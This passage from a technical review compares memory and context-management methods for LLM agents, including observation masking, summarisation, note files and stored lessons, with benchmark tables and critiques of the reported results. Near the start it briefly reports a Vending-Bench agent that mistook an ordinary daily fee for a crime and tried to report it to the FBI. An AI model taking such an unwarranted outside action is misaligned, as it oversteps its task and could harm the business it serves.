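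The transcripts are better evidence for their conclusion. Agents typically assumed that an order had arrived as soon as its due date came, tried to restock too early, and then tried to fix a crisis that didn't exist. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Waiting a few hours would have solved the restocking problem without any stored history.

### Hiding old outputs or summarising them

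In software work, most of the transcript consists of file contents, directory listings and test logs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that such outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents. Observation masking removes the old ones. At step t, the program replaces the output oᵢ of each earlier step i as follows:

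oᵢ′ = pᵢ if i < t − M, and oᵢ otherwise

Here pᵢ is a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", and M is the number of recent outputs to keep. All of the model's reasoning and actions stay in the prompt, so the prompt still shows that the agent opened a file, and the agent can open it again. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends the technique for tool-heavy work in which the agent no longer needs old results.

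Masking slows the growth of the prompt but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of 300 tokens per step, masking would shrink the prompt at step 1,000 from 301,700 tokens to about 62,000, assuming that outputs again make up 84% of each step, ten of them stay visible, and each of the rest is replaced by a ten-token placeholder. Summarising can stop the growth. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, once 31 steps have built up, a model condenses the oldest 21 together with the previous summary and leaves the latest ten unchanged.

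They compared both methods with the full transcript on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the latest ten outputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Backbone model | Full transcript | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
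| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

Masking and summarising both cut costs by between 42% and 57% in four of the five set-ups. Summarising is more complicated but was no more successful overall. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces the success rate, but both did for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. Masking lowered that agent's rate by four points and summarising by nine. A developer should therefore test the agent with the full transcript as a baseline before adopting either method.

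Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost per task. Summaries also tended to lengthen the runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 with masking, perhaps because the summaries obscured signs of failure that would otherwise have made the agent stop. With Qwen3-32B, however, masking made the runs longer.

The number of outputs left visible also needs tuning. On OpenHands, another program for coding agents, keeping ten outputs made results much worse, and masking matched summarising only after the researchers raised the number to 58. They suspect that OpenHands needs more because it leaves failed retries in the transcript, whereas SWE-agent removes some of them. All of these tests involved coding, where outputs are long and the agent can usually fetch them again, and masking helps less where outputs are short.

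The two methods can also be combined. Lindenbauer and colleagues masked outputs from the start and waited much longer before summarising. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar combination for teams of agents. The program first hides long, old results, then summarises only if the transcript keeps growing. It never separates a tool call from its result, and the agent can look up the original details in a log.

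### What a summary leaves out

In *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested summaries written by twelve recent models. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had a model condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued with only the task and the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

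These conditions were harsh. The agent got only as many further steps as the original run had needed, and even an agent with the full history might sometimes have needed more. The coding histories also averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on the stopping point, so the summaries had to be a few hundred tokens long. No developer would need to summarise so little text. The success rates are therefore better evidence of what summaries lose than of how often agents fail in practice.

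The loss depended on where progress on the task was stored. The table shows the average success rate (%) by how much of the original run the agent had completed when the researchers stopped it.

| Task and starting point | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding, edited files but no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
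| Coding, original files and no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |

A search agent's findings exist only in its transcript, so cutting the transcript later puts more of them at risk, but a coding agent's edits are already saved in the files. When the coding agent's transcript was cut a quarter of the way through, the files alone worked as well as the files with a summary. When it was cut later, the summary added about 14 points, probably because it included information that wasn't in the files, such as which fixes the agent had rejected and what it planned to do next.

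Chen and colleagues found two main kinds of error. If a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. If a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop early with a wrong answer. The second error is harder to notice because the run looks finished. A summary prompt should therefore require exact values, rejected options, and a clear mark on anything still unconfirmed.

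The timing of summaries also matters. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent programs now routinely summarise the transcript well before the context window is full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a program that waits for the limit leaves the agent working among outdated text for many steps, while one that summarises at fixed intervals may interrupt a sub-goal and erase something the agent is about to use. The end of a sub-goal is a more natural time to summarise.

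A developer can test what their system's summaries lose by copying the design of *CTXAgent* (2026), whose tasks contain planted facts and standing rules that the agent needs later. If the agent breaks a rule only after the program has summarised the transcript, the summary is the likely cause.

### Notes in files

An agent that keeps note files chooses what to save, whereas a summary covers whatever the program feeds into it. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, announced a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a directory on the developer's own system. It also introduced context editing, which clears old tool calls and results as the transcript approaches the limit.

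Anthropic tested the memory tool and context editing, which clears old text from the transcript, on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two together improved it by 39%, so context editing accounts for about three quarters of the combined gain. If these are relative gains, an agent that scored 50 without either feature would score 64.5 with context editing and 69.5 with both. Adding the memory tool to context editing would then improve the score by about 8%.

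Anthropic didn't test the memory tool alone, so the figures don't show how much notes would help an agent that keeps its full transcript. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of tasks or the scores, so we can't tell whether the extra 8% is more than chance. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded their context limit. If the baseline agent in the main test also hit that limit, much of the 39% gain came from completing tasks that the baseline could not finish.

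Notes help only if the agent rereads them. The Vending-Bench agents had a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long report in the scratchpad every day but never read one back. GPT-4o mini used its note tools about equally often whether it could see 10,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, although notes should matter more when the history is short. A person who played the same game noted suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, details that summaries tend to drop.

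Notes also take up part of the prompt. *Agent Memory* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index of its notes at the start of each session.

### Fifteen memory methods on tool-use tasks

EvoMemBench (Wang et al., May 2026) is the broadest comparison of these designs. It uses six datasets to test memory within and across episodes, for both knowledge and execution. The test of execution within one episode uses 200 BFCL tasks, 50 each with a file system, a vehicle, a trading account and a travel-booking service.

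Wang and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make them depend more on memory. In one original task, the user asks the agent to create a directory called "temp" and move a report into it. In the new version, the user first asks for the "temp" directory and then asks the agent to move the report into "the directory you created". The move command needs the exact name, which now appears only in an earlier turn.

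The backbone model was DeepSeek-V3.2. Each of the 15 memory methods updated its store after every turn and cleared it at the end of the task. When a prompt exceeded the token budget, the program cut the early history but kept the memory. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.5 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 39.5 |
| Best memory method | 43.0 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
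| Difference | +14.5 | +14.0 | +7.8 | +8.5 |

The published 64K scores for the vehicle domain contain an error. They include values such as 73.2%, which is impossible with 50 tasks, and nearly all of them match the file-system progress scores in another of the paper's tables. In the other three domains, the best method led by 8.7 points at 64K, so the error probably doesn't change the overall result. At 128K, six of the 15 methods did worse than no memory, two of them by only one task.

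Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps most when the budget is small, because it can replace history that the program has cut. Their token counts suggest a different explanation for most of the gain. The table compares the agent without memory at the smallest and largest budgets, and also gives the score of ReasoningBank, the best method at 16K, 32K and 128K.

| Domain | Tokens per task, no memory, 16K | Tokens per task, no memory, 128K | Solved, no memory, 16K (%) | Solved, no memory, 128K (%) | Solved, ReasoningBank, 16K (%) |
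|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 82,104 | 83,920 | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| Vehicle | 97,262 | 96,226 | 38 | 44 | 60 |
| Trading | 54,125 | 199,725 | 8 | 46 | 16 |
| Travel | 65,028 | 64,076 | 16 | 20 | 34 |

These are totals over all the steps of a task, so each prompt was far shorter. In three domains, the larger budget hardly changed the total, so most transcripts already fit into 16,000 tokens. ReasoningBank made most of its gain in those three domains, where there was little lost history to replace. It turns experience into short strategic advice, which may have helped in the same way as StateAct's restated goals, by putting useful information next to the decision. If so, a better prompt might have achieved much of the same gain. ReasoningBank also used about twice as many tokens as the agent without memory.

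Only the trading tasks really tested how well the agent copes with lost history. On these tasks, A-MEM, the best memory method at 16K, raised the success rate from 8% to 34%. Doubling the window to 32K without any memory raised it to 40%. External memory is a reasonable substitute when a larger window isn't available, though the larger window did slightly better in this test.

The scores are also noisy. On the travel tasks, ReasoningBank solved 34%, 50%, 28% and 36% as the budget rose, although the budget should have made little difference there. Picking the best of 15 methods also inflates that method's lead.

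The two methods that compress the history fell furthest short of their purpose. MemAgent repeatedly overwrites a fixed-size memory, and MemoBrain condenses recent events into a compact state. At 16K they solved 26.0% and 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 28.5% without memory. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost detail. A summary may record that the agent created a directory but omit its name, and a function call with the wrong name fails. The explanation is plausible, but the gaps are only five and seven tasks, and at 32K MemAgent was slightly ahead of the no-memory baseline.

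*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), however, argues that the latest steps plus a short running summary are enough for tool-heavy work in a single session, with no external store or search. The two positions are compatible if the latest steps contain the exact values that the next call needs. The rewritten BFCL tasks were designed so that the latest steps often lack those values.

### Searching the agent's own record

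An indexed store can keep far more detail than a summary if the details survive storage and the search finds them. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 2,496 questions about recorded agent runs in six fields, including web browsing, software and databases. Each memory system, using Qwen3-32B, processed a whole run and then answered questions about it.

With the full transcript in its prompt, Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly. Existing memory systems scored between 12.3% and 46.1%. Only AMA-Agent, the researchers' own system, had a higher overall score than the full transcript, at 57.2%. The full transcript was also often the best option in individual fields.

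A further experiment measured the losses from storage and search separately. In the grid world BabyAI, the model answered 46% of the questions when given only the original steps that contained the answer. Given four systems' stored versions of the same steps, it answered between 27% and 37%. When the systems also had to find the right entries, it answered between 20% and 26%. With MemoryBank, storage lowered the score from 46% to 27%, and search lowered it by only one more point. HippoRAG2 lost less in storage but more in search, where the score fell from 37% to 21%.

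AMA-Agent is designed to fix both problems. For each step, a model extracts the objects involved, what changed and what caused the change, and the program links these into a graph. To answer a question, the system fetches the five closest entries and checks whether they are enough. If they aren't, it follows links through the graph or writes a script to search for exact words. Its score fell to 43% without the graph and to 44% without the extra search tools.

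Zhao and colleagues also tested some of the systems in a working agent, which is harder than testing them with questions about a finished run. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, and Spider2, a set of database tasks.

| Memory | TextWorld | Spider2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47.5 | 23.5 |
| AMA-Agent | 51.5 | 26.2 |
| Embedding search | 37.5 | 21.4 |
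| HippoRAG | 27.5 | 23.8 |
| MemoryBank | 31.5 | 17.2 |
| Mem0 | 30.0 | 15.6 |

AMA-Agent had only a small lead over the full transcript, and its developers reported that result themselves. Most of the other systems made the agent clearly worse than keeping the full transcript did. The case for an index is stronger in longer runs. On computer-generated runs of different lengths, accuracy with the full transcript dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's accuracy stayed high for runs of up to 128,000.

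## Reusing lessons from earlier tasks

Reflexion's notes are meant for retrying the same task, but a lesson stored for later tasks has to help with one the agent hasn't seen. Methods that store such lessons differ in what they keep and how they retrieve it, but most follow the same steps.

### From one run to the next task

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, describe how their method, AWM, learns routines on WebArena's map site:

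1. **Collect.** The agent works through the map tasks in order. At the start, its memory holds only descriptions of basic commands such as clicking and typing.
2. **Label.** A language model reads each finished run and judges whether it succeeded. The program learns only from runs that pass.
3. **Distil.** A model extracts routines that other tasks could share. From the first few map tasks, it extracts "find a place by its name". It also replaces specific values with placeholders, so on a shopping site "dry cat food" would become "{product-name}".
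4. **Store.** The program saves the routine as a short description and a series of steps. Each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action.
5. **Retrieve.** The program keeps a separate collection for each website, so it only has to pick the right site.
6. **Insert.** The site's routines go into the prompt for the next task.
7. **Update.** A later task asks for the zip code of a place. The agent follows the stored steps to find the place and works out the rest itself. The model then saves a longer routine, "get the zip code of a place".

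If the judge accepts a failed run at step 2, AWM turns that run into advice for later tasks. A developer who already has solved examples can skip the judging and have AWM write all its routines before the test.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons by comparing an agent's attempts at training tasks. The agent uses Reflexion to retry tasks it fails. A model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, or looks for good habits shared by successes at different tasks. The model maintains a list of rules with four commands: add, edit, upvote and downvote. A new rule starts with a score of two, each upvote or edit adds one, and each downvote subtracts one. The program deletes a rule when its score reaches zero, so two downvotes in a row remove a new rule. *ExpeL* uses voting because even a successful run can contain bad steps that lead to a misleading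 rule.

At test time, ExpeL's prompt contains the whole list of rules and the successful practice runs most similar to the current task. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that it consistently beat their baselines in three domains. But since the agent receives rules and runs together, we can't tell from its overall score which of them helped.

ReasoningBank also learns from failures, but it stores separate strategies and retrieves those from similar tasks. The table compares these three methods with ACE and its playbook.

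| Method | Learns from | Stores | Adds to the next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Failed and successful attempts at one task, and groups of successes | Rules and successful runs | All the rules and a few similar runs |
| AWM | Runs judged successful, or solved examples | Routines with placeholders | The routines for that website |
| ReasoningBank | Successful and failed runs | General strategies | Strategies from similar tasks |
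| ACE | Each finished task | A playbook of advice | The playbook |

### Routines from the agent, strategies from people

With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of the 812 WebArena tasks. Wang, Mao and colleagues compare this with 23.5% for BrowserGym, an agent without memory that reads each page in two formats. The fairer baseline is BrowserGym with only the page format that AWM uses, for which they report 15.0%. That total looks too low, because this version's scores on the five sites range from 14.8% to 25.5%. AWM led it by 13 to 31 points on those sites.

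WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so a routine learned on one task may almost solve another from the same template. To check for this, the researchers kept only one task from each template, 197 in all. AWM solved 33.2% and the agent without memory solved 20.5%. AWM's gain was still nearly 13 points without the near-copies, even though it had far fewer tasks to learn from.

The same experiment compares the agent's routines with SteP's human-written strategies. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on each site.

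| | Shopping | Content management | Forum | GitLab | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, same page format | 17.2 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| SteP, written by people | 37.0 | 24.0 | 59.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| AWM, written by the agent | 30.8 | 29.1 | 50.9 | 31.8 | 43.3 |

AWM's overall score of 35.5% is 2.5 points above SteP's 33.0%, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points if the two scores are independent. The results by site are more informative. SteP's human-written strategies scored higher on shopping and the forum, while the routines collected by AWM's agent scored higher on maps and content management. A developer could reasonably write instructions for the parts of a system they know well and let the agent collect routines for the rest.

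Both sets of advice were tailored to the benchmark, since people wrote SteP's strategies specifically for WebArena and AWM learned from the test tasks as it went along. Their value also depends on the agent that uses them. Adding SteP's strategies slightly lowered the score of AgentOccam, which was better equipped.

### Lessons against a better prompt

A program can also look for better instructions by trial and error and put them in the fixed prompt, as the prompt optimiser GEPA does. *M★* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) compares GEPA with ReasoningBank and with a simple search for similar past runs, using GPT-5.4 Mini for all three. Besides ALFWorld, it uses HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, and PRBench, which grades legal and financial reasoning. The table shows success rates for ALFWorld and grades for the others, all out of 100.

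| | ALFWorld, new rooms | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | HealthBench, health data | HealthBench, emergencies | PRBench, legal | PRBench, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24.2 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| Similar past runs | 71.4 | 78.0 | 26.5 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 73.8 | 58.0 | 31.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 33.0 |
| GEPA | 85.7 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 56.8 | 44.9 |

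ReasoningBank improved all four medical and professional scores and did better there than the past runs. In ALFWorld, it made no difference in new rooms, and the agent solved three fewer tasks out of 50 in familiar ones. GEPA roughly matched ReasoningBank on HealthBench and beat it everywhere else without a run-time store. However, GEPA could test its instructions on graded validation tasks, which ReasoningBank doesn't do. A developer who has such tasks should try optimising the prompt before building a store of lessons.

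A memory store can still add something to a good prompt. Pan and colleagues' own system, MSTAR, searches for a different memory program for each kind of task, and it beat GEPA in five of the six columns. But MSTAR also optimises the instructions that each program gives the agent. When the researchers removed those instructions, the score on LoCoMo fell from 0.459 to 0.353, so MSTAR's lead comes partly from better prompting.

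### EvoMemBench: new questions about shared material

EvoMemBench's cross-episode tests again use DeepSeek-V3.2, but the memory store now carries over from one task to the next. The knowledge test has 884 tasks in 120 groups. The tasks in a group share background material that is new to the model, such as a system of rules. The prompt supplies this material, so memory can add little except experience of working with it.

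Wang and colleagues divided the groups into easy, medium and hard according to how well DeepSeek-V3.2 did without memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a plain average of the three levels added.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.1 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Embedding search | 50.0 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 23.9 |
| AWM | 46.0 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 21.1 |
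| ReasoningBank | 42.7 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| ACE | 44.8 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 24.8 |

Every memory method beat the baseline on hard tasks, but none did on easy tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps with difficult work and can hurt when the model already has what it needs. This is plausible, but their definition of difficulty exaggerates the contrast. The hard tasks are those where the baseline got nothing right, so any change could only raise the score, while the easy tasks include some that the baseline got right by luck. Even the weakest memory method scored 3.6% on the hard tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would probably have solved a few of them in a second run without memory. GPT-5-mini, also without memory, scored 14.4%, more than any memory method.

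Averaging the three levels removes most of this bias and leaves ACE three points ahead of no memory. ACE's 13.0% on hard tasks depends heavily on a few answers, because it is the unweighted average of its scores in four fields, one of which appears to have only nine hard tasks. ACE solved three of those nine, which contributes 8.3 of the 13 points. If every task counted equally and each field were split evenly by difficulty, ACE would score about 7% on hard tasks and ReasoningBank about 8%. ACE also used roughly three times as many tokens as the agent without memory.

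### EvoMemBench: tools, web search and ALFWorld

Memory helped more on tasks that require the agent to act. Besides the 200 tool-use tasks, EvoMemBench has 100 web tasks from xbench-DeepSearch and 170 from WebWalkerQA. The table shows success rates in percent. The tool-use rates are averaged over the four domains, and the ALFWorld rates are weighted by task type. A-MEM is a general store of linked notes.

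| | Tool use | xbench | WebWalkerQA | ALFWorld | Tokens per tool task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 | 74.0 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 55,787 |
| Embedding search of past runs | 65.5 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 186,477 |
| A-MEM | 56.5 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 82.0 | 181,298 |
| AWM | 54.5 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 71,258 |
| ReasoningBank | 68.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 79,927 |
| ACE | 43.0 | 77.0 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 109,272 |

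On tool use, ReasoningBank solved 47 more tasks than the agent without memory, a difference far too large to be chance. It solved only six more than the embedding search, but used less than half as many tokens. This is good evidence for distilling, since short strategies worked about as well as long records.

ReasoningBank made no difference on the file-system tasks but raised success on the vehicle tasks from 36% to 82%. A simple keyword search of past runs did better, reaching 88%. When a few past runs help this much, the agent probably didn't know some convention of the interface. A developer could identify that convention and put it in the prompt, as with the "in/on" quirk in ALFWorld.

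ACE did much worse than the baseline without memory on some tasks. Its success rate was 14% on the trading tasks, compared with 54% for the baseline, and 21% on ALFWorld's cooling tasks, compared with 61%. Its runs were also about a quarter shorter than the baseline's on the trading tasks and about a third shorter on the cooling tasks. Something in ACE's playbook may have made the agent stop too early, though only the transcripts could confirm this. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, however, ACE solved 82%, compared with 58% for the baseline.

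In ALFWorld, most memory methods beat the baseline, with A-MEM solving 29 more tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend procedural memory, such as routines and strategies, for this kind of work because those methods ranked best as a group, although the best single method was a general one. The baseline also looks weak. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 93% of a similar set of ALFWorld tasks with the ReflAct prompt, so better prompting might have produced much of the same gain.

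In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, lessons from one tool domain generally helped in the others, perhaps because the same habits, such as checking an intermediate result before the next call, are useful in all of them. When the researchers moved lessons between types of household task in ALFWorld, the effect was less stable and more often neutral or negative. A routine for heating an egg contains steps that are wrong for cooling a lettuce. A developer who plans to share one store of lessons across several kinds of task should therefore test each combination.

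### Lessons or the runs themselves

He and colleagues compared their raw-transcript baseline, here with the two most similar past runs in the prompt, with ReasoningBank and three other methods:

- Memᵖ writes step-by-step workflows.
- G-Memory stores general insights along with condensed past runs.
- SkillPro keeps a pool of skills, and the agent picks one at each step.

All the methods used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. They built their memory stores from training tasks and froze them before testing. BigCodeBench consists of programming problems, and Mind2Web scores single steps on recorded web tasks. The table gives each benchmark's own score out of 100.

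| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Mind2Web | BigCodeBench | AppWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| Raw past runs | 73.1 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 69.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Memᵖ | 76.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 78.0 |
| SkillPro | 47.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 55.0 |

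He and colleagues point out that distilled lessons can beat raw runs on web tasks, but this result is less impressive when compared with an agent that has no memory. On WebShop, every kind of memory lowered the score, though three of the four distilling methods lowered it less than raw runs did. On Mind2Web, only ReasoningBank beat the agent without memory, by 1.4 points.

On the tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and τ²-Bench, raw runs clearly helped, and three of the four distilling methods did worse than raw runs. The exception was G-Memory, the one method that keeps condensed runs alongside its insights. A likely reason is that tool calls need exact function names and arguments, which a worked example contains and a general strategy tends to omit. G-Memory's nine-point lead over raw runs on τ²-Bench amounts to only nine tasks, so it may be due to chance.

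Distilling runs into lessons did not save tokens here either. In ALFWorld, the agent used about 235,000 tokens per task with raw runs and 254,000 with ReasoningBank, compared with 76,000 without memory. These figures include the tokens used to build the store, averaged over only 134 test tasks, so the average with distilled lessons would fall with longer use.

ReasoningBank's results on tool use are hard to reconcile with EvoMemBench, where it was the best method. The benchmarks differ, and in EvoMemBench the memory store kept growing during the test. The model may matter even more. In both experiments, the model had to write the lessons as well as follow them, and a 4-billion-parameter model may do both badly.

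*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (Shen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for lessons, using Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model. On WebShop and SWE-bench Verified, the agent did better with lessons than with raw records of past runs, and better with either than without memory. On competition mathematics, raw solutions worked slightly better than lessons. The researchers suggest that the record of an agent's run is full of irrelevant page text and tool output, while a mathematical solution is mostly useful reasoning. Performance eventually fell as they put more past runs in the prompt, but it held up better with lessons.

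Some of the lessons' advantage may come from being based on more evidence. For each training task, the model wrote its lesson after reading four attempts, which could include failures, while the raw version contained one successful attempt. *Beyond Retrieval* avoids this problem with its single-run design.

Shen and colleagues' lessons are also specific. Each one describes the type of task, gives a detailed workflow and lists mistakes to avoid. For software tasks, the prompt calls for concrete file paths, function names, search patterns and test commands. If distilling usually fails by losing such details, the obvious remedy is to ask for them.

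### How many lessons to keep

As a store grows, it covers more situations but also collects more lessons that repeat each other. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how limiting the store's size affects an agent in ALFWorld. Its system, MACLA, breaks past runs into short procedures, each with a goal, conditions for using it, actions and an expected result. MACLA merges a new procedure with an old one when their similarity is above 0.85. This process reduced 2,851 training runs to 187 procedures.

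With room for 25 procedures, the agent solved 64.1% of the tasks in new rooms. It solved 85.6% with room for 100, 90.3% with room for 200, and 0.2 points less with room for 300. The researchers attribute the drop to redundant entries that make retrieval noisier. But 0.2 points is less than one task if the test used the usual 134, and the store held only 187 procedures when it had room for 200. The results show the benefit leveling off but don't establish that a larger store does harm. The best size also depends on how varied the tasks are, and ALFWorld has only six types.

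When the store is full, MACLA removes the procedures with the lowest value of:

U = 0.5 × α/(α + β) + 0.3 × min(1, n/10) + 0.2 × (1 − age/maximum age)

Here α and β count a procedure's successes and failures, and n is the number of times the agent has used it. A procedure at a quarter of the maximum age that has worked in eight of ten uses scores 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85. A procedure at half the maximum age that has worked in one of four uses scores 0.125 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.345, so MACLA is much more likely to remove it. The procedures that MACLA removed had an average success rate of 42%, compared with 79% for those it kept. The rule needs a reliable signal of success during use. The researchers chose the three weights on ALFWorld, so other tasks may need different ones.

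MACLA also uses these counts to decide when not to use a stored procedure. If none has a high enough expected value for the current situation, the model acts without one. Replacing this selection method with a simpler one lowered the success rate in new rooms from 90.3% to 81.2%. Changing from 200 slots to 300 had a far smaller effect.

Shen and colleagues found that the agent did best with a medium-sized store of lessons. They grouped similar lessons, kept only the most typical one from each group, and varied the number of groups. Very small stores lost useful information. Lessons retrieved from the full store were more similar to the new task, but the agent did worse with them than with those from the medium-sized store. The closest matches are often similar to each other as well, so four retrieved lessons may be versions of the same one.

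To capture this, the researchers score a set of retrieved lessons as:

Q = R − λS

A set of lessons scores Q = R − λS, where R is the average similarity between the lessons and the new task, S is the average similarity among the lessons, and λ sets how heavily repetition counts. With λ at 0.6, two lessons that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the task and 0.95 to each other score 0.8 − 0.57 = 0.23. Replacing the second lesson with one that has a similarity of only 0.7 to the task but 0.5 to the first lesson raises the score to 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Q predicted the agent's improvement best with λ near 0.6, but the correlation was still only 0.25, so Q is a rough guide.

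Their retrieval system uses the same idea. For WebShop, it sorts 1,135 lessons into 44 groups, such as product types, and takes candidates from the five groups closest to the new request. The model then chooses among them. This improved on plain similarity search in WebShop but made no clear difference in mathematics, where the lessons may already have been varied enough. A developer can get part of the benefit more simply by merging near-duplicate lessons and then trying a few different numbers of stored lessons on validation tasks.

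## When stored lessons make the agent worse

The EvoMemBench agent did far worse on the trading tasks with ACE's playbook in its prompt than without memory. Lee and colleagues call such losses memory-induced degradation, meaning that the agent fails a task with memory that it would have solved without it. In their November 2026 study of WikiTrace, they trace these failures to individual lessons.

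### The WikiTrace results

Lee and colleagues ran three trials on eight test suites, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the backbone model. PlanCraft, which the other studies here do not use, is a set of Minecraft crafting problems. The table gives average scores out of 100. "Lessons only" is an agent with the same lessons as WikiTrace but no access to the runs they came from.

| Test suite | No memory | ExpeL | AWM | ReasoningBank | Lessons only | WikiTrace |
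|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 51.0 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-Bench retail | 86.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
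| AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 80.3 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank improved the average by one or two points, and each did worse than no memory on at least one suite. WikiTrace improved it by 10.7 points. More than half of that gain came from the two PlanCraft suites, and the average gain on the other suites was 6.6 points. The lessons alone account for 7.5 of the 10.7 points, so most of WikiTrace's lead over the older methods comes from better lessons rather than from the links to past runs.

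The agent solved about 94% of ALFWorld tasks without memory. With ReasoningBank, it solved on average 4.7 of the ten tasks it usually failed, but failed 12.3 of the other 225. With WikiTrace, it solved 8.7 of the ten and failed 1.7 of the others.

### What caused 355 failures

To find the causes, Lee and colleagues examined 355 runs in which the agent had memory and failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run without memory and identified the step where the failed run went wrong. It could attribute the failure to a stored item only if the agent referred to that item in its reasoning or followed the item's steps.

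| Cause | Symptom in the transcript | All five methods | Lessons only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | The agent acts on a false belief about the environment | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The item was out of scope | The agent adds a step that belongs to another kind of task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a sound item | The agent draws a conclusion that the item doesn't support | 45 | 2 | 6 |
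| The agent missed a better item | The agent follows one item and neglects another that fits better | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | No stored item bears on the mistake | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 355 | 62 | 46 |

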